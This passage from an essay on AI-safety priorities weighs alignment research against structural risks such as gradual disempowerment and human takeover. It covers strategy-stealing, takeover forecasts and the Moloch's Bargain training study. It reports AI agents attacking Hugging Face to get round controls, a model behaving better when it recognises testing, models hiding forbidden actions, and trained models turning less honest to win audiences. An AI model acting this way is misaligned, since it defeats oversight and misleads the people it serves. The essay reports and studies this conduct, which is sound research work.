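If alignment is still unsolved, B has to stop and work on it. Greenblatt guessed that a month's delay might give B a 50% chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than one month to finish first. Leads between one and three months make up two of the six months in the range, so B finishes first a third of the time. Its alignment work has succeeded in half of those cases, so B's people keep control in 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6 of all cases, a third of the original chance. In another sixth, B wins with an AI that its people can't control, and in the remaining two thirds,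 A wins.

Greenblatt did not think this loss supported the paper. B's people lost because they failed to align their AI in time, while A's people didn't care about staying in control. Greenblatt would call that misalignment, which may be the better label. But B had so little time because A would not wait, and pressure from a rival is one of the main things people mean by a structural cause.

### Does the alignment tax end?

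Greenblatt saw the underlying disagreement as whether B would have to delay once or keep delaying indefinitely. Greenblatt hoped that a single delay could produce AI systems that actively help people stay in power and align the next generation of AI. Those systems might fail, but Greenblatt counted that as another one-off reduction in the odds of success.

Krueger expected developers to keep facing a choice between safety and speed. An obedient AI might offer to build its owners a successor that has a 90% chance of being aligned and will beat their rivals if it is, and they might accept. After seven such successors, the chance that the latest system was aligned would be below half. Krueger also expected that checking alignment would continue to take a lot of time and resources. Even if an AI were perfectly aligned, trusting it without strong evidence would be reckless, and a rival that skipped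 the checks would move faster.

We can extend Greenblatt's arithmetic to see how much this matters. Suppose that each new generation of AI delays B by another month and has an independent 50% chance of success, and that A never waits.

| Alignment work B must do | Chance B finishes first | Chance every attempt succeeds | Chance B's people keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, alignment already solved | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
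| One month, once | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| One month, twice | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| One month, three times | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

By the third tax, B has lost even the largest possible lead. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out governments, which might force A to slow down, but it shows how quickly the outlook worsens if the tax recurs. A one-time tax looks plausible if each generation of AI can check the next reliably and with little effort. If people must keep doing much of the checking, Krueger's view looks stronger, because they would have to examine ever more capable systems while their competitors kept advancing.

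### Whose power survives?

Even if Greenblatt is right about the tax, the argument applies only to the assets people already own. An AI can look after someone's stocks and land, but most people get much of their economic influence from their work, and an AI representative can't preserve the value of labour that nobody wants to buy. A perfectly loyal AI could protect a family's small savings while the family's share of national income collapsed.

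*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a similar view. It expects economic power to become highly concentrated among people, but it doesn't expect humanity as a whole to be disempowered. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will come from capital and go to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from newly built AI could push those wages down to subsistence level, or governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

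Participants in the 2025 discussion stated the distinction even more plainly. One sceptic of the paper thought that if alignment were solved, some people could easily stay in control and keep everyone else alive at little cost. The sceptic put the cost of feeding the whole world at about 1% of global output. An opponent answered that letting everyone live as comfortably as they do today would take closer to all of today's output, though a much larger economy would make that easier too. The sceptic didn't think the typical person should find the prospect reassuring.

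So the two sides can agree on what will probably happen and disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. If a hundred people owned nearly all the AI and everyone else lived on their generosity, someone who worries about humanity as a whole losing control to AI might consider this bad but not the worst outcome. Someone who worries about citizens losing their hold over governments and employers would think that what they feared had already happened. Better alignment could even make this arrangement more secure, since the owners' AI would defend it.

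Defenders of the paper haven't fully answered sceptics of its stronger claim, that every human loses power. One co-author argued that competition would push people to give AI systems real decision-making power whatever the law said, and that much of the harm would come from complex interactions that are hard to oversee. That explains why oversight might weaken, but not why every owner would fail to take back control. A sceptic then asked for a simple story in which each step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values nobody endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

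Kulveit argued that companies and states will deploy most AI, so the systems may be loyal to an organization whose interests match people's less well than they seem to. Greenblatt replied that directors and shareholders would be too shrewd to put an AI in charge of an organization's mission in their place. Kulveit answered that this overestimates how much control individuals have even now, since chief executives and prime ministers often serve the organizations they nominally run in return for money and status. Greenblatt's view seems right about a founder who holds most of the votes, but less convincing about millions of small investors whose pension funds vote for them.

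In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another of the paper's co-authors, argued that competition could drive a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned. He gave the English aristocracy as an example of owners who lost their share as the economy changed. The example shows that ownership at the start of a transformation guarantees little. But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, and they didn't have advisers as good as the best industrialist's. Strategy-stealing would give today's owners such advisers.

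Duvenaud had earlier asked whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together, a question that evidence might settle. If neighbouring states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, Duvenaud was unsure whether the diplomats would negotiate a treaty or invent new kinds of threat that made one impossible. Greenblatt accepted that it was possible for everyone to seek power and end up with almost nothing, but saw no plausible case for it.

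### Obedient AI and ethical AI

So far "aligned" has meant that an AI does what its owner wants. It could instead mean that an AI acts on its own ethical judgment, in which case it might refuse an order or protect people who don't own it. Advocates sometimes switch between these meanings, but strategy-stealing works quite differently under each.

With obedient AI, people keep their influence only if they ask for the right things. Wei Dai's main objection to Christiano was that an AI that follows its user's wishes will also carry out the user's mistakes. It would do worse than an AI that understood the person's real goals and pursued them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned systems could exploit human errors. Some strategies might also be too complex for a person to understand, so the person couldn't approve them.

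Christiano answered that the AI would follow what its user would prefer on reflection. It would understand a wish such as "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", so it wouldn't wait for an order to start a car company. Wei Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano used a narrow meaning to argue that the AI was safe and a broad one to argue that it could compete. Christiano said that the narrow examples described steps in training and that the finished system would know far more. Somebody still has to decide what a user would want on reflection, and the user may not be able to check.

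Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, worried that people who lack wisdom may not get it from an obedient AI built to satisfy them. For example, Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have warned him that the controls would harm Venezuela. Either he didn't ask or he didn't act on the answer, and it isn't clear why AI advisers would have changed that. People may also avoid an AI that challenges their religion or politics and choose one that flatters them.

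One reader replied that people who ignored good advice would lose influence to those who took it. If only 1% of people listened, humanity's control over the future might shrink a hundredfold but not vanish. Byrnes pointed out that this doesn't help with problems that require nearly everyone to cooperate. If half of all decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty to stop a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

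An ethical AI might do better on these problems. It could warn a board in terms the board couldn't ignore, refuse to help a ruler arrest the opposition, or decline to join a race its owner wanted to enter. It would give people with little property some protection, which strategy-stealing doesn't. But they would depend on the AI's goodwill, so this is no longer an argument that people keep their power. Byrnes also noted that developers would be building wisdom into the system against some users' wishes, and would probably have to get its values right the first time.

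Competition can also push ethical AI systems out of use. Companies may choose to buy a system that never refuses requests over one that sometimes does. Keeping the ethical system in use would then require laws or agreements between developers, and establishing those is structural work.

A reader of Krueger's later post *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* shared Krueger's bleak view of present institutions but preferred to call many of these difficulties "human safety problems", which would mean studying why people act unsafely and how to make them safer. This framing fits Wei Dai's and Byrnes's examples, in which an owner asks for the wrong thing, better than it fits Critch's boards, each of which would slow down if it could trust the others.

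### How far the argument supports a low priority

For a researcher who mainly fears that all of humanity will lose control to AI, the argument is a principled reason to put alignment first. Its predictions could be tested, and it would look much weaker if checking AI systems took more resources with each generation, or if large owners could no longer redirect companies they legally controlled. Critics have not yet shown in convincing detail how every owner with a loyal and capable AI would lose out.

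Strategy-stealing is a much weaker reason to deprioritize structural risk for someone who cares whether most people keep real influence. Researchers who rely on it should say which outcomes they are trying to prevent.

Krueger also argued that nobody can assume alignment will be solved. Until it is, competition affects how much time developers have to work on it. In Greenblatt's own model, B's people keep control one time in six when B delays by a month. If an agreement made A wait for the same month, B would again finish first half the time, and its people would keep control in a quarter of cases. To match that without the agreement, alignment researchers would have to raise B's chance of success from 50% to 75%. Nothing in the model implies that this improvement would be easier to achieve than the agreement.

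## Does alignment have to be solved first?

Many alignment researchers accept that structural risks are real but say that alignment has to come first. Some mean that misaligned AI would kill or disempower people sooner than any slow process could. Others mean that nothing else matters unless alignment succeeds, or that structural problems can wait because aligned AI will be better at solving them than people are now. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, they might think an AI takeover could be close but doubt that aligned AI would do much for citizens whose government no longer needed them.

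### How soon could a takeover happen?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had written about strategy-stealing seven years earlier, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He meant a situation in which AI systems are in control and a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would stay exceptionally high even if they did.

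In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said the risk of takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also thought there was roughly a one in three chance that companies would build superintelligence within a year without a slowdown.

Christiano knows the field unusually well, having helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. But these are personal estimates of something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a track record. An August 2026 investigation by the research institute METR gives them some support. It found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The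 agents were trying to get past a test, which is far less ambitious than trying to run a country, but they did get round controls that their developers had relied on.

If Christiano is even roughly right, alignment researchers have a good reason to discount slower dangers. Wages and the taxes on them would probably take years to collapse, and a takeover in 2028 would come first. New fields also take years to become useful. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) argues for more work on how good the future will be if humanity survives, but concedes that this work might not produce benefits before superintelligence arrives. The work looks more worthwhile if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away. Leaders in the 2026 survey who expected such AI soon were keener on work against misaligned takeover.

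A 50% chance of takeover within three years halves the value of work that pays off only after that period, and a 10% chance reduces it by a tenth. Neither discount is nearly large enough to explain why more than ten people work on technical safety for each person working on power concentration. The date of a disaster is also a poor guide to when people should start preventing it. If a treaty takes six years to negotiate and states will need it in eight, diplomats have to begin within two years, even though other dangers may arrive sooner.

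Some structural dangers may arrive as early as a misaligned takeover. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect the risk of human takeover to come before the risk of AI takeover. AI systems helping a president or chief executive would start with that person's money, staff and authority, so they could succeed with less ability than systems acting alone. A researcher who ranks problems purely by date should therefore put AI-enabled human takeover near the top.

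Christiano's own warning is partly about competition. He told Patel that if developers built a dangerous system and then delayed its release, the delay might do harm, because security at the leading companies is too weak to stop someone from stealing the system or the methods for building it. In his summary of the interview, Patel describes the danger that China would take the technology, after which American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano wanted companies to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their secrets. The pause would give alignment researchers more time, but it addresses a problem created by competition.

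Timing therefore gives researchers a principled reason to put misaligned takeover ahead of gradual disempowerment, but a much weaker reason to put it ahead of human takeover or the race between developers. Even if misaligned takeover is the earlier danger, preventing it doesn't remove the risk of gradual disempowerment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that other failures could come earlier and faster, especially if developers fail to align superintelligence on the first try, but still expects gradual disempowerment by default if they succeed.

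### Does anything else matter if alignment fails?

A fair tax on AI companies would not help people killed by a misaligned AI. In this sense, alignment is necessary for a good future, at least once somebody builds AI that could take over. A society could avoid the problem for a time by not building such AI, but rivals would have to agree to hold back, and helping them agree is work on structural risk.

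Handling structural risks may be necessary too. If every AI system obeys its owner and a few owners use their systems to rule everyone else, alignment has not produced a good future. In a toy model where both are necessary, the chance of a good outcome is a × s, where a is the chance that developers align advanced AI and s is the chance that people handle structural risks well, given that developers have aligned it. The value of s already includes any protection people would get from having aligned AI on their side, such as the ability to copy a rival's strategy.

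The numbers below are invented. They compare someone who is gloomier about alignment with someone who is gloomier about institutions.

| Toy model | a = 0.5, s = 0.8 | a = 0.8, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome | 40% | 24% |
| Gain from one more percentage point of a | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Gain from one more percentage point of s | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

Raising a by one point helps only if people go on to handle structural risks, so the gain is s. Raising s by one point helps only if developers have aligned AI, so the gain is a. An extra point is therefore worth more on whichever chance is lower. Someone who thinks developers will probably fail at alignment and institutions will probably cope should prefer a point of alignment, while someone with the opposite expectations should prefer a point of structural safety, even though both agree that alignment is necessary.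 "Nothing else matters" is true only if a is zero, which would make structural work useless, just as alignment work would be useless if s were zero.

Forethought uses a similar formula to compare the benefits of raising humanity's chance of surviving this century and raising the expected value of the future if it does. If the chance of survival is 80% and the future's expected value is 10% of its potential, to use illustrative figures, adding a percentage point to the value does eight times as much good as adding one to the chance of survival. In a discussion of *Should We Aim for Flourishing Over Mere Survival?*, William MacAskill noted that this part of the argument holds as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 90%, though it weakens as the risk rises. If the chance of survival were 50%, as in Christiano's coin flip, the ratio would fall from eight to five.

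We can't use Forethought's 10% directly as a value for s, because it covers much more than structural risk, including whether future people treat digital minds well and use distant galaxies wisely. A researcher could think that humanity will miss out on most of what it could achieve in space and still expect ordinary voters to keep their influence on Earth.

The toy model also treats every structural failure as a total loss, which many alignment researchers would dispute. Suppose that people who lose their influence still live long and comfortable lives, and that this outcome is worth half as much as a good one. An extra point of a is then worth 0.9 points in the left-hand case and 0.65 in the right-hand one, while an extra point of s is worth 0.25 and 0.4, so alignment has the higher return in both cases. In the right-hand case, alignment moves ahead once a structural failure preserves more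 than a third of the value of a good outcome. Which work comes first can therefore depend on whether comfortable powerlessness counts as a catastrophe, and better forecasts would not settle that question.

The comparison also depends on how much work each point takes. In the left-hand case of the original model, structural work does more good for the same effort if a point of s takes less than five-eighths as much work as a point of a. Crowding affects this, because the first researchers in a field usually find the easiest improvements. Suppose 600 people work on alignment and 30 on structural risk, consistent with the headcounts, and each doubling of a field adds a fixed number of points. Adding one person then increases the structural field by a percentage twenty times larger than it would the alignment field. If a doubling adds the same number of points in both fields, the extra person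 does about twelve times as much good on structural risk, even with a at 0.5 and s at 0.8.

However, a doubling may achieve far less in one field than in the other. Forethought guesses that work on how well the future goes is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two roughly cancel out. These are very rough guesses, and they cover a broader subject than structural risk. Still, they show that knowing a problem must be solved, or that few people work on it, isn't enough to decide what a researcher should do next.

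### When a race changes both chances

In the model so far, a and s vary independently, but competition can lower both. It reduces a by cutting the time for alignment work, as in Greenblatt's model. It may also reduce s by leading companies to hand decisions to AI sooner and lobby harder against limits on its use. Christiano's estimates also depend on speed. He told Patel that the one-year risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down much.

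Suppose an agreement to slow the race raised a from 0.5 to 0.55 and s from 0.8 to 0.83. The chance of a good outcome would rise from 40% to about 46%. Technical research alone would have to raise a to about 0.57 to achieve the same. Most of the agreement's benefit comes from the increase in a, so someone who cared only about avoiding a misaligned takeover might still want to work on it. But researchers who know how to train models may not know how to bring about such an agreement, and a failed attempt would leave a unchanged.

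Alignment work can also affect structural risk. Methods that make a model do what users ask make it a more useful product, so companies may deploy it sooner and replace people faster. But methods that make a model honest could help voters and officials see what is happening to them. Which effect is larger depends on what researchers align the model to do, and an average over all alignment research would hide this.

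Forethought describes a subtler connection. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and the future achieves 19% of its potential if people survive. In the badly run world, the risk is 38% and the future achieves 1%. The simple average of the two futures is 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they saved the badly run world, because catastrophes are much more likely there. The expected value of the future they saved is therefore only 1.9%, so saving it is worth about a fifth of what the simple average suggests.

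For alignment, this means the research makes the most difference where developers would otherwise have released something dangerous. A society that lets them do so may also be bad at restraining a would-be dictator or protecting citizens who have lost their jobs. The research would still be worth doing, but researchers who multiply its effect by an average s would overrate it. It is unclear how strong this connection is, because Forethought invented the figures and alignment could turn out to be a hard technical problem that even careful developers fail to solve. Forethought calls the direction of the effect debatable.

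### Can structural problems wait for aligned AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and then criticize, an argument for leaving problems other than alignment until later. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and any work on other problems will have been wasted. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve those problems. Either way, the argument concludes, alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

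*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more specifically that people would be better able to respond to a slow loss of influence than to a misaligned takeover or an AI-enabled coup. By the time anyone sees a takeover or coup coming, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will resist any attempt to stop it. The paper argues that people could watch a slow loss of influence unfold, understand it much better than they do today, and use powerful AI to respond. If the process threatened to leave everyone powerless, everyone would have a strong incentive to stop it.

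This is a good reason to put off some of the research. An economist who designs a tax on AI profits today has to guess which companies will earn them and how much work people will still do. In five years, the economist may have real figures and an AI assistant that can test thousands of designs. But a strong incentive to act helps people only while governments still listen to them.

Jan Kulveit has often heard the argument for waiting, particularly from alignment researchers. He allowed that gradual disempowerment might be just another problem that better thinking can solve. He was tempted to retort that these researchers want to keep people in control by having people do exactly what AI systems tell them, but he called that a strawman. His serious reply is about whose AI will do the thinking.

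Kulveit expects companies and states to control the most capable AI systems, whereas the argument for waiting depends on a superhuman AI that faithfully represents "us". By the time such systems exist, weaker AI will already have made these institutions less dependent on people, and the institutions will decide whom the advanced AI serves. If people wait for aligned AI to repair the relationship between citizens and the state, the AI may be aligned to a state that no longer wants to repair it.

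Even an individual's own AI might be less helpful than it sounds. One participant in the 2025 debate imagined asking a wise and harmless assistant what to do. The assistant answers that people are losing their influence and need to reform the government on a massive scale, but that it unfortunately can't advise on anything that might destabilize the government.

The strength of Kulveit's reply depends on how quickly AI advances. If superintelligence arrives within a year, weaker systems will have had little time to change what companies and states want, and today's institutions will decide whom it serves. Voters would still have some influence over those institutions, but a few executives or officials might end up controlling the AI, so human takeover would be the urgent structural problem. If progress takes ten or twenty years, the erosion Kulveit describes has much more time to happen,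 and people have more time to notice it. Kulveit grants that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first. At either speed, people need to settle who directs advanced AI before they can rely on it to protect them.

### What has to happen early

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, a long manual search for new drugs now will make little difference once it does. They expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences to come late enough that preparing now has limited value, though they would like a few people to build expertise.

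They would not wait to work on a problem if it will arrive before AI can manage it, or if the chance to solve it will disappear early. Human takeover is an example of a problem that could arrive too early. If a small group used moderately capable AI to seize a country, it would control the more capable AI that came later, and nobody else could ask that AI to restore the balance of power.

Chances to reduce structural risk can disappear because early decisions last. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules may affect how many drones they build later. Institutions also move slowly. Politicians serve for years at a time, so those who take office shortly before superintelligence arrives may still be in office when it does. Smarter AI could draft a treaty in seconds, but states might still need years to agree on it.

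Some agreements are also easier to make before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China could promise now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make the deal. Within a country, nearly everyone might support safeguards against one-person rule today, but the likely winners would oppose them later. Such agreements work only if they bind the winner, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard to arrange.

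The case is less complete for gradual disempowerment. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss Kulveit's scenario under "new competitive pressures", where they think some opportunities could close early. But most of their examples concern coups, treaties and space. Some opportunities are fairly easy to identify. Citizens can win limits on government power more easily while the state still depends on income tax. Researchers who want to know whether citizens are losing influence also need measurements from before the loss, which no later AI can collect. Much of the detailed design of taxes, benefits and new forms of voting could reasonably wait.

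Waiting also assumes that decision-makers will use the help when it comes. Rules on purchasing and data privacy could keep advanced AI out of government offices at important moments, and officials might follow only the advice they already agree with. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to change those rules and train staff early. They also want developers to decide in advance how an AI should respond when, for example, a president gives an order that may conflict with the constitution.

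Even where waiting makes sense, it may affect priorities less than it seems to. Forethought thinks later AI often justifies discounting early work heavily, but that such work can still be very valuable after a 90% discount. In the crowding example, an extra person did about twelve times as much good on structural risk. With a 90% discount on that work, they would do about as much good in either field.

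Alignment researchers already expect to leave part of their own problem to future AI. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution as they improve. Researchers still work on alignment now because people need AI they can trust before they hand it the rest of the problem. People also need companies and governments that will direct the AI towards public ends, so the same reasoning supports some early structural work.

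Alignment researchers who plan to turn to structural problems after solving alignment may by then have much less power to do anything about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies by choosing where to work, and could together refuse to work for any company or government that crosses agreed limits. These researchers will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

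## Is it right to prefer well-defined problems with quick feedback?

Alignment researchers tend to pick problems where an experiment can quickly prove them wrong. Few structural questions are like that, which may be a good reason to leave them alone. But a danger can be large even if ideas about it are hard to test, and how hard they are to test depends partly on whether anyone has tried to build the tests.

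### Why feedback matters

Most research ideas fail, so researchers make progress largely by discarding bad ones. A researcher who can test an idea in a week can try about fifty a year, while one whose tests each take five years can try eight in a forty-year career.

Suppose a team has a new way of training a model not to deceive its users. It trains one copy of the model with the new method and another with the old one, tests both in situations that weren't in the training data, and counts how often each one lies. Within days the team knows whether the method helped on that test, and another team can repeat the comparison.

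Researchers studying how AI changes a state's dependence on its citizens can't compare the same country with and without AI. Taxes, armies and ministries change over years, and wars, recessions and elections affect them at the same time. Researchers also have to decide what counts as dependence, since a government might get less of its revenue from taxing wages and still need its citizens' votes.

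Economic models can give faster answers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) estimates what happens to public finances in the 27 EU countries when automation moves income from labour to capital, which governments tax more lightly. In the main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, but the deficit also rises if public services grow with demand. Automating more of the public sector then widens the deficit in all but two countries, because governments lose more in tax than they save.

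A government in this position could shrink public services relative to the economy, raise taxes or charge people fees, and its choice would affect whom it depended on. The model leaves out that choice, as well as job losses, which would probably increase the deficit further. A researcher can change the assumptions and quickly get a new answer, but may wait years to learn which assumptions were right.

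Quick feedback can also mislead people who study AI models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The team measured how accurately the tools reproduced that activity. The scores improved, but they were a poor guide to whether the tools were useful. The team learned far more by trying the tools on practical tasks, where they often did poorly.

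A fast test is useful only if its result reflects what researchers care about. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed that awareness inside the model, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

### A researcher's impulse to look away

In February 2025, soon after the paper on gradual disempowerment appeared, an alignment researcher described an uncomfortable reaction to the subject in an online comment. The researcher hadn't read the paper, but had been thinking for months about similar arguments that people might lose control of the future even if developers solved alignment, and couldn't refute them. The researcher had many ideas for alignment work but didn't know what to do about gradual disempowerment, and so felt "an impulse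 to dismiss away" the concern to justify carrying on with work that was already laid out.

The commenter decided to stay with alignment because it was tractable, which is a sound reason. Someone whose experiments are going well gives up a lot by dropping them for a subject where they don't know how to begin. But the commenter thought that other people in alignment and governance should consider working on gradual disempowerment.

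The impulse to prefer well-defined problems with quick feedback is a bias, because it leads people from "I don't know what to do about this" to "this probably isn't a problem". A risk is no smaller because nobody knows how to reduce it. Someone who avoids structural risk purely because it looks intractable should still think it is as large as they did before choosing their work. They should also reconsider that choice if somebody finds a promising project, but they won't be looking for one if they have dismissed the risk.

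A lack of ideas is also weak evidence that a problem is intractable if the researcher has hardly looked for any. Hundreds of people have spent years finding workable alignment experiments, but very few have looked for equivalents in gradual disempowerment. A researcher who spent three months looking for a usable question and failed would have a much better case that the problem is intractable. We can't tell from one candid comment how many colleagues feel the same impulse.

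### Searching under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) accuses most alignment researchers of working on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them. He compares them to the drunk man in the joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

Part of Wentworth's explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months trying to get a model to reveal what it knows, realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left are working on easy problems.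 Wentworth admits that the easy problems could be the right ones, since selection would favour them whether or not they were.

He also thinks people avoid hard problems by reflex. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hardest part of her problem, sees no way to start, and turns to something easier. She finds a justification only afterward, perhaps that a simpler version will still help or that future AI systems will do the rest. The researcher who commented in February 2025 described having much the same reflex, but was aware of it.

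Wentworth criticized how people do alignment research and wanted the field to recruit people with the technical skill of a physics postdoc. Physicists would have no obvious advantage at keeping governments answerable to voters. Still, selection probably works even more strongly against structural research, where a newcomer may have nothing to show after several months. Few people do structural research, which fits that explanation, but this would also be true if researchers had tried the subject and rightly concluded that they could do more good elsewhere.

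One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritizing tractable problems, and that he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in a well-known training programme. Another reader disliked the essay's "armchair psychologizing" about why opponents disagree, while a third found its account of flinching insightful.

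The essay's weakest claim is that someone who flinches will always find another justification. If every defence counts as a symptom of flinching, no researcher could show that they had chosen well. It would be fairer to ask Bob which harder problem his results are supposed to help with, and whether he would stop if they didn't help. A good answer would justify working on debate, but it wouldn't show that structural questions are less important.

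### Can solving a well-understood problem do harm?

Wei Dai (2025) makes another argument against well-defined work in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and see that it is unsolved, and illegible if they can't. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see a serious unsolved problem, but they may release it if only illegible problems remain. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones.

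Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, those that leaders can easily recognize, has low or even negative value for preventing existential catastrophe. Dai argues that explaining an illegible problem so clearly that leaders can't miss it would be almost as good as solving it.

Problems with quick feedback are often legible, because a test that convinces a researcher can also convince a chief executive. Leaders can find structural risks hard to act on even when they understand them. An executive may accept the argument about gradual disempowerment and still find nothing wrong with the model awaiting release. In that case, making the risk better known would not delay the release.

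Several readers doubted that leaders wait for even legible problems to be solved. One pointed out that alignment was plainly unsolved and that nobody in charge was halting development. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expected competition to make companies release a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

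This objection weakens both halves of the argument. Suppose there is a 30% chance that leaders would hold a system back for two years until somebody solved a legible problem. Solving it immediately would then bring the release forward by about seven months on average. If the chance were zero, solving the problem wouldn't bring the release forward, but making other problems legible to those leaders wouldn't delay it either. The advice therefore depends on how companies and governments respond to known dangers, which is a structural question. Researchers could study it by looking at past releases.

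Work on legible problems may also help researchers solve later ones. Wei Dai reconstructs Paul Christiano's counterargument that training today's models on people's ratings builds knowledge needed to align far more capable models. Wei Dai would respond by asking whether some less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

One commenter distrusted any argument that we shouldn't improve something because other people will respond badly. Wei Dai replied that people who make AI more capable could defend their work the same way. A sceptic worried that the argument would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems towards obscure ones that researchers had neglected for good reason.

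The sceptic is right that being hard to explain doesn't make a problem important. The argument is a good reason to put some effort into making structural risks clear to decision-makers. It is a much weaker reason to stop work on legible faults in systems that companies have already released, because that work can't make those releases happen sooner.

### Choosing by time to payoff

Anthropic's interpretability team recently made this kind of choice. Its main aim had long been to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now focuses more on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some new basic research (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

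Lindsey's reasons are mostly about need. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If monitors can't rely on written reasoning, they need tools that inspect the model's internal activity.

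This is a good argument for short-term work within interpretability, but it would be a poor general rule for choosing between risks because it doesn't distinguish how soon researchers learn whether something works from how soon it becomes useful. Someone who surveys how officials make decisions today can find out within months whether the survey is reliable, but its main value may come in ten years, when others repeat it and compare the answers. Requiring work to be useful within 18 months would rule out that survey even though its feedback is quick.

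A short limit makes the most sense for people who expect a takeover within a few years and have skills that could help prevent it. It makes less sense for a whole field, which can spare a few people to run surveys like that one.

### Structural questions that people can test

Two recent studies show that some structural questions allow quick feedback. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether rewarding AI models for winning over an audience makes them less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote competing sales pitches, political campaign messages and posts about news stories, using real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. Another AI model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who explained their reactions and chose the message they preferred.

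El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. Each trained model then competed against its untrained original on material it hadn't seen, and a separate AI model checked the messages for misconduct. The table gives results for the second version. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

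| Job and model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages per 1,000, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 9 → 13 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 23 → 26 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 57 → 72 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 51 → 64 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 17 → 48 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 78 → 55 |

In five of the six rows, the model became more persuasive and less honest, even though it was instructed to stay truthful. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so a model doesn't always have to become less honest to win an audience.

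Most of the misconduct rates were still low in absolute terms. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 189%, but about 95% of its posts still passed the check after training. In their headline figures, El and Zou also pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from Qwen under a different version of the training. The Llama model that made the 4.9-point gain produced 26.2% more disinformation.

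Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, so El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to the simulated result. This helps explain the competitive pressure, since a seller who refused to train its model this way would lose customers to one who did. Researchers could train another group of models on messages picked at random, which would separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of extra training in general.

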